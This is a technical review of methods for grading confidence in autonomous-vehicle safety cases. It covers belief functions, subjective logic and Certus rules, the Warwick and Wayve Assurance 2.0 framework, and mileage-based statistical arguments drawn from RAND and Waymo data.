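*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, by Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche, keeps the uncommitted part of belief theory but sets disbelief to zero. Confidence in a claim is then a single number, and the remainder up to 1 is uncertainty, so ordinary Bayesian network software can do the arithmetic. The model separates doubt about whether evidence is trustworthy from doubt about whether it is appropriate for the claim. If the report on the paired tests is rated 0.95 for trustworthiness and 0.90 for appropriateness to C3, confidence in C3 is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

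When a claim has two independent sources of support, the model multiplies each source's confidence by its appropriateness, then combines the products so that either source alone can support the claim. In the paper's example, the first source has a confidence of 0.8 and an appropriateness of 0.9, and the second has 0.7 for both, so the result is 0.72 + 0.49 − 0.72 × 0.49 = 0.857. Raising the confidence in the first source from 0 to 1 raises the result from 0.49 to 0.949. A chart of such ranges, longest first, shows which inputs affect the result most. The team tried this on a safety case for a walking-assistance robot, using a network of 65 nodes.

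The rule for subclaims that are needed together to support a claim is less convincing. It multiplies the result by the subclaims' average weight. With weights of 0.9, 1 and 0.9, the pedestrian case gets 0.933 × 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.91 = 0.750. But the same weights also determine how much a missing subclaim lowers confidence. If an assessor gives every subclaim a weight of 0.5 to show that none is critical, confidence in the top claim cannot exceed 0.5, however good the evidence. Hobbs and Lloyd's separate leak avoids this limit.

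Wang, Guiochet and colleagues later developed the approach into a fuller Dempster-Shafer model with more kinds of argument step, again built around trustworthiness and appropriateness. According to Diemert, its results are sensitive to the parameters, so Wang's team developed a way to calibrate them by asking experts to assess small fragments of argument. They also applied the model to a safety case based on the European rail signalling standards. Idmessaoud and colleagues recently built on this work with a model in which the assessor gives two numbers for each subclaim, one for how strongly its truth supports the parent claim and one for how strongly its falsity counts against it. The assessor no longer has to choose between Cyra and Górski's two rules for C3, but must supply twice as many numbers.

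### Scores for a small car's lidar

*A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* applies belief functions to DeepNNCar, a remote-control car that carries a camera, a lidar (a laser distance sensor) and a Raspberry Pi computer. The safety case is about automatic emergency braking when one such car follows another. The developers scored attributes of the lidar from their own tests and judgement:

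| Attribute | Scores |
|---|---|
| Measurement range | 0.8 at 0–3 m; 0.6 at 3–6 m; 0.5 at 6–12 m |
| Scan frequency | 0.4 at 2 Hz; 0.6 at 4 Hz |
| Programming language | 0.5 for Python; 0.8 for C++ |
| Hardware experience | 0.6 for knowledge of motors; 0.7 and 0.8 for two control and communication techniques |

An expert weights the attributes, again by intuition, and an algorithm based on Dempster-Shafer theory merges them into one score for the evidence. This score is hard to interpret because it mixes measured precision (the 0.5 for distant objects) with a person's knowledge (the 0.6 for motors). A high score for a team's training could offset a low score for a sensor that measures badly at nine metres, without making the sensor any more accurate.

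Above the evidence, the method drops belief functions and each item passes up a single score, so uncommitted belief is lost where the evidence joins the argument. A claim that needs all its subclaims takes their lowest score, under the weakest-link rule, and a claim that needs only one takes the highest. The example applies these rules incorrectly. The paper states that the case must hold both when the leading car is stationary and when it is moving, but the example joins these two branches with OR. If braking behind a stationary car scored 0.9 and braking behind a moving one scored 0.3, the top claim would get 0.9 instead of 0.3.

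### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, uses the same three parts as belief functions and adds a base rate, a, for how likely the claim would be with no evidence at all. The four numbers form an opinion, (b, d, u, a), for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and base rate. To get an ordinary probability, the assessor gives the claim its base-rate share of the uncertainty:

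projected probability = b + a × u

With a base rate of 0.5, C1 projects to 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90, C2 to 0.95 + 0.02 = 0.97 and C3 to 0.82 + 0.08 = 0.90, the same grades used throughout the example. C1 and C3 match only because the base rate is 0.5. A sceptic who used a base rate of 0.2 for every claim would get 0.87 for C1 and 0.85 for C3, because more of C3's grade depends on the base rate.

Opinions can also come from counts. With r observations for a claim and s against it, the usual conversion is

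b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Working backwards from the uncertainty to the number of observations shows how heavily an assessor has discounted the evidence. C3's uncertainty of 0.16 corresponds to about ten observations, but the validation study has sixty. The assessor has in effect counted each test with a dummy as about a sixth of a fully relevant test.

The conversion from counts to an opinion is easy to misuse. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) start from a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which they convert to a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They add more uncertainty by hand because the counts don't reflect the quality of the dataset. But the counts support an opinion on whether the detector will find the next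 cone, and they attach that opinion to a claim about the model's performance. If that claim required a recall of 99%, the same 2,440 cones would be strong evidence against it, and a belief of 0.956 would be badly wrong. Likewise, agreement in 57 of 60 paired tests doesn't give a 0.95 probability that the simulator is good enough.

To combine claims that must all be true, subjective logic has a multiplication operator. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018) sets it out as follows, for independent claims x and y:

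b = bₓb_y + [(1 − aₓ)a_y bₓu_y + aₓ(1 − a_y)uₓb_y] / (1 − aₓa_y)

d = dₓ + d_y − dₓd_y

u = uₓu_y + [(1 − a_y)bₓu_y + (1 − aₓ)uₓb_y] / (1 − aₓa_y)

a = aₓa_y

For C1 and C2, the disbelief is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0595. The uncertainty is 0.004 + (0.017 + 0.0475) / 0.75 = 0.09, and the belief is 0.8075 + (0.0085 + 0.02375) / 0.75 = 0.8505. The new base rate is 0.25. Multiplying this opinion by C3 gives the result for all three:

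| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Base rate | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| C2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| C3 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| C1 and C2 | 0.8505 | 0.0595 | 0.0900 | 0.25 | 0.873 |
| C1, C2 and C3 | 0.7663 | 0.0783 | 0.1554 | 0.125 | 0.786 |

The projected probability is again 0.786, the product of the three grades, but a reader can now see that only 0.078 of the 0.214 of doubt is disbelief. The rest is uncertainty, mostly from C3, that better evidence might remove.

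For the same inputs, subjective logic gives a belief of 0.766 and belief functions give 0.662, while the disbelief is identical. Cyra and Górski's rule counts belief in the conclusion only where all three premises have committed support. Subjective logic's multiplication operator counts some cases where one claim has support and another is uncertain as belief rather than uncertainty, so that the projected probabilities multiply correctly. A belief of 0.75 can therefore be a good result under one method and a poor one under another, and a threshold set for one tool is not valid for another.

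The base rate also makes the result depend on how many claims the author splits the argument into. With a base rate of 0.5, three claims with no evidence would jointly project to a probability of 0.125, and ten to about 0.001.

The operator also doesn't solve the problem of the shared simulator, because it assumes that the opinions rest on separate evidence, and the opinions on C2 and C3 do not. Reusing a claim causes a similar problem. *Belief Calculus* points out that two conjunctions that share a claim are not generally independent. If C3 supports both a daytime and a night-time branch, multiplying the branches counts the doubt about the simulator twice.

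### Links, assumptions and defeaters

A safety case has several kinds of step, and multiplication covers only one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an operator to each. Multiplication combines subclaims that must all hold, and its OR counterpart combines alternatives. Fusion combines several sources of evidence for one claim, reducing uncertainty if the sources are independent and averaging them if they are not.

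Every link also has two opinions about its conclusion, one for if the premise is true and one for if it is false. Together they play the role of Toulmin's warrant. Assumptions work the same way. The safety case author can keep a claim conditional on its assumption all the way up the argument, or apply an opinion about the assumption once and mark it as used, so that nobody discounts for it again higher up.

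In the paper's small example, each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence, the top claim reaches a belief of only 0.86 because the support passes through three links. With more realistic evidence, it has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. With no evidence, it is entirely uncertain. Adding one such link above C1, C2 and C3 would lower the belief from 0.766 to 0.728 and add the difference to the uncertainty.

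Herd and colleagues assign complete disbelief to the conclusion when the premise is false. They call this conservative, but in the pedestrian case it would confuse uncertainty with disbelief, which subjective logic is meant to keep separate. If the simulator is bad, the top claim could still be true or false, so the opinion should be complete uncertainty, and the 0.078 of disbelief in the top claim would become uncertainty. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that these opinions are hard to obtain and that metrics computed on one dataset often violate the independence assumption.

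Defeaters can have opinions as well. In 2025, Herd, Kelly and colleagues formalised defeaters within subjective logic, with one operator for objections that cast doubt on a claim and another for objections that refute it. The skeptical operator turns belief into uncertainty, while the refuting operator turns it into disbelief. Suppose an assessor has a belief of 0.3 in an objection to C3 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, moves 30% of C3's belief:

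| Objection to C3 | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Dummies may not represent pedestrians (skeptical) | 0.574 | 0.02 | 0.406 | 0.78 |
| The real car needs longer to stop (refuting) | 0.574 | 0.266 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

Assurance 2.0's software would treat C3 as unsupported in either case, but here the assessor can see whether to look for evidence or repair the simulator. Herd and Heinemann use the refuting operator to lower confidence when a vehicle in service violates a safety indicator.

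### Certus: grades and rules in words

Diemert and Weber's Certus language avoids both the formulas and most of the numbers. An assessor writes "E1 is high" for a piece of evidence and a rule for each step above it. Diemert and Weber illustrate "high" with a fuzzy set to which values from 0.6 to 0.8 belong fully, and values from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9 partly. A rule for the pedestrian case might read:

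```
Top is cases
  C3 <= low -> low,
  C1 >= high and C2 >= high and C3 >= high -> high,
  otherwise med
```

The first line that fits decides the result. Even if all three subclaims are certain, the top claim gets no more than "high", which would suit a reviewer who thinks that simulation alone can't justify more. In Diemert and Weber's adaptive cruise control example, inspecting the source code likewise can never earn a claim "very high". Under another rule in that example, the claim gets the confidence of the branch about known behaviour if confidence that no unknown interactions exist is at least "high", and otherwise gets that of the weaker branch. A weighted average could not express this condition, but anyone who can read the rule can dispute it.

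Authors can use ready-made macros to generate common rules, and the software checks all rules against twelve requirements for how defeaters should behave. However, relying on macros can be risky. The FUSE macro, for example, scores the levels from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain" and averages them. If C1 and C2 are certain and confidence in C3 is zero, the average is 4, and the top claim is rated "high".

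In the first version of Certus, the bottom of the scale meant no confidence that a claim is true, which could mean either disbelief or ignorance. The version that Diemert and Weber describe in 2026 has nine levels, from "reject" for a claim that is surely false, through "uncertain", to "certain". It rests on possibility theory, which rates how possible a claim is separately from how necessary it is. To check the earlier version, they compared its result for the cruise control example with that of a Bayesian network, which gave 0.39. They found the results consistent, though the network's was perhaps low. This one example with matching inputs shows that the rules behave sensibly, but there is no known correct answer to check either method against.

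| Method | What the assessor supplies | Main assumption | Output | Result for C1 to C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with noisy-AND | A probability for each piece of evidence; a leak, a weight per subclaim and AND or OR for each step | Claims are independent unless the network includes what they share | A probability | 0.786, or 0.799 with the shared fault |
| Cyra and Górski | A verbal decision and confidence for each premise and inference; a rule for each step | The words correspond to the chosen numbers, and separate arguments are independent | Belief and plausibility | 0.662 to 0.922, or 0.662 to 1 if a false premise leaves the claim open |
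| *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* | A confidence for each piece of evidence; a weight for each link | No evidence counts against a claim | A confidence, with the rest uncertain | 0.786 with weights of 1 |
| Subjective logic | An opinion for each piece of evidence; two opinions for each link | The opinions rest on separate evidence | An opinion and a projected probability | Belief 0.766, disbelief 0.078, uncertainty 0.155; projected 0.786 |
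| Certus | A word for each piece of evidence; a written rule or macro for each step | The rules reflect how the claims support each other | A word, defined as a fuzzy set | "High" under the rule above, if all three are "very high" |

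## How has the approach been applied to a driving system that learns end to end?

An end-to-end driving system uses a single neural network, trained directly on data, for the whole driving task. A modular system instead has separate software for perception (detecting a pedestrian), planning (deciding to slow down) and control (working the brakes). In 2025, engineers at the University of Warwick and the London company Wayve applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end system, AV2.0. They produced a detailed scheme for dividing up the safety case, but their case study assigns no confidence grades.

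A safety case is harder to divide into smaller claims when the driving system is end-to-end. In a modular vehicle, the argument can follow the software's modules. The claim that the vehicle stops for pedestrians becomes three claims: the detector finds them in time, the planner brakes for everyone the detector finds, and the brakes respond. If a test car hits a dummy, engineers can check whether the detector found it. A single network may have no output that means "pedestrian", so there may be no recall figure to put in the safety case. Some end-to-end networks do report the objects they detect, but a correct report doesn't prove that the driving decision used it.

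In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues had already warned that engineers may be able to trace a requirement only to an entire neural network or a broad set of training data. In AV2.0, a single network does all the driving, so tracing a requirement to it does not show which part of the system meets that requirement.

The whole system can still be tested, but according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public evidence for such systems is still mostly benchmark results, and formal verification is much less developed. The paper predicts that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms to monitor or constrain the network. A monitor would restore one boundary between components, so the safety case could have separate branches for the network and the monitor. However, a monitor that has to catch pedestrians the network misses needs its own way of detecting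 them.

Another option is to divide the argument by driving situation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this in GSN for SimLingo, a learned system that also takes instructions in ordinary language. The argument's goals are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones in situations such as intersections, overtaking and reversing. The Warwick and Wayve team instead divides the developer's work.

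### Phases, stages and factors

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, start from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A substitution step replaces this with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and a side claim adds that the requirements are complete and correct. Below this, they divide the case into phases of the V-model, a common picture of engineering in which each level of requirements has matching tests. They then divide each phase into lifecycle stages taken from standards:

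| Phase | Lifecycle stages | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineering | Elicitation, analysis, specification, checking, management | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 |
| Verification and validation | Analysis of what needs testing, planning, test case design, setup of the test environment, test execution, closure | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 |
| Post-deployment | Operational monitoring, incident and event handling, change management, field update and maintenance | ISO/TS 5083 |

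Chen and colleagues include component development under requirements engineering rather than giving it its own subcase. This is awkward for a system that learns its driving behaviour through training. None of the fifteen stages is about training the network, so a developer would have to remember to include claims about it under one of them.

The last level comes from manufacturing, where quality engineers trace a fault to one of six factors: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Chen and colleagues redefine all six around "material", which now means the documents and data that go into or come out of a stage. The right-hand column applies the new definitions to test execution in the pedestrian example:

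| Factor | Meaning in a factory | Meaning in the framework | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Raw materials and components | Input, intermediate and output artefacts | Results of the simulation runs |
| Method | Procedures | Processes that transform the material | Procedure for running and logging the tests |
| Machine | Equipment | Tools that help to create the material | The simulator |
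| Man | Skills and staffing | People responsible for creating the material | The test engineers |
| Environment | External conditions | Organisational context, policies and physical conditions | Company rules on reporting failed runs |
| Measurement | Accuracy of data collection and inspection | Evaluation of the other five factors | Checks on each item above |

Weather and traffic enter the case through the definition of the ODD, which is classed as a material, rather than under "environment", which doesn't refer to the road here. Measurement supplies a side claim about each piece of evidence in the other five factors' branches and has no branch of its own.

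### One branch of the AV2.0 case

The case study covers the material of requirements engineering, the people in verification and validation, and the methods used after deployment. The branch most relevant to a learned system runs from the top claim to the requirements and data:

1. The vehicle is acceptably safe.
2. The vehicle meets all its requirements.
3. The requirements engineering phase supports this, including its analysis stage.
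4. The artefacts for requirement analysis are appropriate.
5. The evidence is a refined set of requirements, a prioritised set and an analysis report.

Each piece of evidence then has a measurement claim. A validation report supports the claim that the refined requirements meet the quality criteria in the relevant standards, such as being accurate, consistent and limited to one need each. For the prioritised requirements, the developer also needs a scoring report from OASISS, a method for assessing datasets that Warwick and Wayve developed together.

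The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps in OASISS. Assessors first check whether the dataset includes the conditions the vehicle is likely to meet, even those outside its ODD. For example, the dataset for a system that will operate in London should include snow even if the system isn't designed for it, because it sometimes snows there. Assessors then check whether conditions appear in the dataset about as often as they do in the deployment area. Finally, the developer can argue that the system is safe despite any shortfall.

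Chen and colleagues call the dataset a key artefact, but their table doesn't list it as evidence. The table lists only the OASISS report, as support for a claim about prioritised requirements. A reviewer questioning the data would have to start from a row on a different subject.

The branch also has no defeaters. Chen and colleagues include them in their general account of Assurance 2.0, but the worksheets have columns only for subclaims, evidence, measurement claims and measurement evidence. If a reviewer objected that the recordings contain very few children after dark, the worksheet would have no column for the objection, and the developer could still call the row complete.

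### Completeness, effort and automation

Chen and colleagues say that the three levels ensure exhaustive coverage of the safety arguments. The levels are a good checklist, because a team that has thought only about test results will also have to consider who ran the tests and with which tools. But covering every development activity doesn't ensure that the team has identified every way the vehicle could hit a pedestrian. For example, every claim in the three published tables could be true of a vehicle that brakes too late to avoid hitting children.

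The parts of the pedestrian example fit into separate stages of the framework. The scenario catalogue supporting C1 is a material of test case design, the results supporting C2 are a material of test execution, and the simulator in C3 is a machine of test environment setup. The framework would prompt the developer to find evidence for each, but the developer would have to add the argument that the three together show the vehicle meets the collision limit, because no stage is an obvious place for it.

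The approach takes considerable effort, since fifteen stages, each with five factors and a measurement of each factor, give at least 150 subcases, not counting doubts. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the diagram with fifteen Excel worksheets, one for each of the five factors in each phase, and the case study fills in three. In these three, two of the five requirements stages have no entries because other stages already cover them, although the framework is meant to produce claims that don't overlap. The row for test execution repeats the claim about test environment setup, probably because of a copying error.

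Chen and colleagues leave software that turns the worksheets into Assurance 2.0 diagrams for future work. They expect it to reduce manual work and inconsistencies, but they don't report how long the worksheets took to fill in or compare them with drawing the diagrams by hand.

### What happens to confidence

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues name confidence measurement as a remaining limitation of Assurance 2.0, along with the handling of residual doubts, defeaters and confirmation bias. Their framework helps by requiring someone to check every piece of evidence and record the result. But the claims about these checks, such as that a change log has passed its audit or that a test manager is suitably qualified and experienced, are all-or-nothing. The tables give no word, score or probability for confidence in any claim or piece of evidence, and the framework has no rule for carrying confidence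 up the argument to higher-level claims. Chen and colleagues conclude that their qualitative criteria are insufficient for complex evidence and leave the quantification of confidence to future work.

Adding probabilities to the worksheets and multiplying them wouldn't work. The test manager's CV is evidence in four of the six testing stages, so multiplication would count one doubt about one person four times. All fifteen methods in the post-deployment table rely on audit reports against the same two standards, so they would fail together if one team carried out every audit badly, but multiplication would treat them as separate checks. Many of the claims also aren't necessary for safety. For example, an underqualified test manager gives a reviewer less reason to trust the tests but doesn't make the car more likely to hit anyone.

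OASISS could supply a number, though the case study gives no score. A later paper from Warwick, by Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, shows what one might look like. It sorts driving conditions into 32 categories, such as clear weather on a highway by day in light traffic at low speed. It then compares each category's share of the test scenarios with its estimated share on the road. The total variation distance between the two is

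D = ½ × the sum of |share of scenarios − share on the road| over all categories.

The distance between two mixtures runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Nobody knows the true shares on the road, so the method combines observed counts with prior expectations. It varies the weight given to those expectations, which produces an interval instead of a single distance.

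In a synthetic example with 1,600 scenarios, the distance between the mixture of conditions in the scenarios and the estimated mixture on the road was 0.0011 to 0.0045, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are highly representative. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation uses the scenarios' own counts as the observations of the road. The road estimate therefore gives a weight of 1,600 to the scenarios and between 5 and 20 to the prior expectations, so the two mixtures were bound to agree. Comparing the scenarios directly with the expected conditions, using the paper's probabilities, gives a distance of about 0.11. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that test scenarios and road estimates often share a source, and plan to deal with this dependence.

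Even a sound distance measure would not be a grade for C1. Developers deliberately include extra night driving and bad weather because those conditions are dangerous, so a useful test suite can be further from ordinary traffic than a poor one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues still describe their ultimate goal as putting such measurements into a complete Assurance 2.0 case.

### Adelard's templates for doubt

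The 2021 Adelard templates, which Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl, allow doubt to be expressed within the argument. They cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. The sensor template has separate claims for the algorithm, the data and the training process, so it covers training, which the Warwick stages leave out. Chen and colleagues object that the templates lack a general decomposition scheme and are hard to apply by hand to a large system. This is fair, but the templates include reusable patterns for confidence in evidence and for defeaters, which would fill gaps in the worksheets.

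The evidence pattern divides the claim that a piece of evidence demonstrates something into two parts: the evidence purports to demonstrate it, and the evidence is trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest attributes into which an author could expand "trustworthy". Here they are as questions, with invented checks for the report behind C3:

| Part of the pattern | Question | Check on the simulator report |
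|---|---|---|
| Purports to demonstrate the claim | Is the report about the claim at all? | It compares simulated and physical outcomes, and doesn't just describe the simulator |
| Relevant | Does it apply to this system and use? | The tests used the network now in the vehicle |
| Traceable | Can a reviewer find where each result came from? | Each result links to a log and a simulator version |
| Consistent | Do the records agree? | The logs show the same 57 matches as the report |
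| Reliable | Could faulty measurement have produced the result? | The team calibrated the track's speed sensors before testing |

Bloomfield and colleagues would support trustworthiness with good process, competent people, configuration management tools and adequate security. The Warwick worksheets collect much the same material, so a developer could use them for the trustworthiness half of the pattern. The developer would still need evidence about how the vehicle drives.

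Evidence about other evidence must also be trustworthy, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this can make the argument recursive. When many items depend on the same grounds, they suggest addressing trustworthiness in a separate top-level claim. For AV2.0's post-deployment methods, a reviewer could then examine the quality of the audits once instead of fifteen times.

Under the defeater pattern, confidence in C3 would fall from 0.90 to 0.85 if the dummies added 0.05 of doubt. The pattern requires a side claim to justify this calculation, but Bloomfield and colleagues call this calculus of confidence a research topic. In many cases they expect reviewers to work on the defeaters until none is significant, and then to describe confidence simply as "adequate". The pattern therefore lets reviewers record a grade but includes no general method for choosing one.

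Bloomfield and colleagues also list specific defeaters and possible remedies, drawing on workshops with outside experts. If the data may not represent the real world, the developer can add data, justify how it was collected and compare the distributions of features. The developer can also test for overtraining, where a network fits its training examples too closely. If nobody can trace a requirement to a part of the network, the developer can test that requirement more or narrow it. They accept that such measures may reduce a doubt without removing it, and that narrowing a requirement can limit what the system may do. A developer who can't show that AV2.0 stops for pedestrians after dark could restrict the claim to daylight, but would have to keep the car off the road at night.

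## How does confidence change as test and road miles accumulate?

A short formula shows how slowly road driving builds confidence in the top claim.

### How far a fleet must drive without a failure

Suppose a vehicle fails at a rate of r per mile, and every mile carries the same risk regardless of what happened in the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with confidence c that the rate is below r, a developer needs a distance that a vehicle failing at rate r would complete without a failure with a probability of only 1 − c. Setting e^(−rn) = 1 − c gives

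n = −ln(1 − c) / r.

For c = 0.95, the numerator is 3.0, so the fleet has to drive about three times the distance in which one failure is expected. If the limit in the running example is one pedestrian collision per million kilometres, the fleet must drive 3 million kilometres without hitting a pedestrian.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles for a fleet as safe as human drivers, and about 96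 deaths would occur over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

Any failure during the test increases the distance. These figures extend the formula with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of rare events:

| Failures during the test | Pedestrian claim: under 1 collision per million km | RAND's claim: under 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
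|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.7 million km | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.3 million km | 578 million miles |
| 3 | 7.8 million km | 711 million miles |

The developer has to choose the row before testing starts. A developer who moves down a row after each collision gets several chances to pass, so a vehicle right at the limit would pass more than 5% of the time.

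### The mileage today

Driverless fleets have now covered distances that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million through March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in July.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. The 2013 national rate implies about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would still have a 5% chance of having none over that distance.

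For more common outcomes, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The reduction is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Even allowing for chance, the rate is very likely below a sixth of the human one. For pedestrians, the data show 7 injury crashes, against about 93 for human drivers. The arithmetic used in the table gives 95% confidence that the fleet's rate of such crashes is below one per 33 million kilometres.

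In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared automated vehicles with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only the crashes that met this test, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

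The judgement is subjective, but it has the advantage of coming from outside Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in their data. Waymo was the only company they could compare with human drivers, because other companies publish little or no mileage data.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 95% in RAND's calculation means that a vehicle with a failure rate exactly at the claimed limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the developer knew before the test. A developer with a good simulation study and a well-designed emergency braking system should need fewer miles than one with neither.

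Bayesian inference can take this into account, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has such detailed knowledge. An assessor who picks a convenient curve as the prior adds assumptions without evidence, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions when there are few or no failures.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore adapted conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers had developed for systems such as nuclear protection. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it to changes of software and city. The method has three steps:

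1. The assessor states a partial belief: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The goal is stricter than p, the limit the developer wants to claim. The assessor also sets a floor, since even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre.
2. A theorem identifies the prior that fits this belief and gives the lowest final confidence. If there are no failures, it puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. A vehicle that barely misses the limit is the hardest kind of bad vehicle to detect by driving.
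3. Bayes' rule updates this worst-case prior on the miles driven.

For failure-free driving, the confidence after n miles is very nearly

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)],

and solving for the distance that gives confidence c yields

n = ln { [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − θ) / θ] } / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues use the human death rate as the limit and set a goal of one-hundredth of that rate. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it meets the limit. One who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million.

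The requirement is as low as 69 million miles because most of the confidence was there before the test. The miles only have to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing those miles without a death, so if the initial 90% was too optimistic, the test probably won't correct it.

The method makes the grades in a safety case useful, because the developer's confidence before driving can serve as θ. In the pedestrian example, suppose C1, C2 and C3 had supported a limit of one collision per ten million kilometres with a confidence of 0.746. The developer could then claim a looser limit of one per million with 95% confidence after about 2.1 million collision-free kilometres instead of 3 million. But if the case had supported only the limit of one per million, no amount of driving would guarantee more than 0.746 confidence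 in that limit, because the worst-case prior would put all the remaining probability on collision rates just over the limit, which no test could distinguish from rates just under it.

With the same 90% belief and the floor that Zhao and colleagues use, 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, a single death raises the requirement in their formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under the worst-case prior after a death, any vehicle that meets the goal is almost perfect and would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet it. The requirement therefore depends heavily on the floor, and 10⁻¹⁵ is extreme, because at that rate all American traffic would cause one death in about 300 years. A floor of 10⁻¹² would lower the requirement to about 920 million miles.

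### New software and new places

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but developers keep changing the software and sending the vehicles to new places. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles without a death before the developer updates it. The assessor has some confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
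|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The same figures apply to a move from one city to another. In the last row, the new version needs 170 million miles, which is surprisingly more than the first version needed from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first assessment started with a 90% prior belief about that version itself, whereas the second started with only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the first. An assessor who has equally good design evidence for the new version should use that evidence directly.

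Even 1% of doubt matters a great deal here, and a recent case shows why developers can't assume that an update works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the US road safety regulator NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so a crash count would have missed the problem.

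Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that dividing them by release would leave too little data for each, and that researchers pool systems in the same way when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on road safety, but it gives weaker support for claims about the newest release. Waymo relies on its release process and safety case to support claims about that release.

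The ODD also limits the evidence. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles, and the cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall. Hundreds of millions of miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles therefore add little confidence about driving on a freeway in a snowstorm. Salako and Muhammad's review, discussed below, includes confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues. In this method, the developer deploys in stages, and safe operation in each stage supports a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. This is a more formal version of the mileage cap in Waymo's release process.

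### Which crashes count, and against whom

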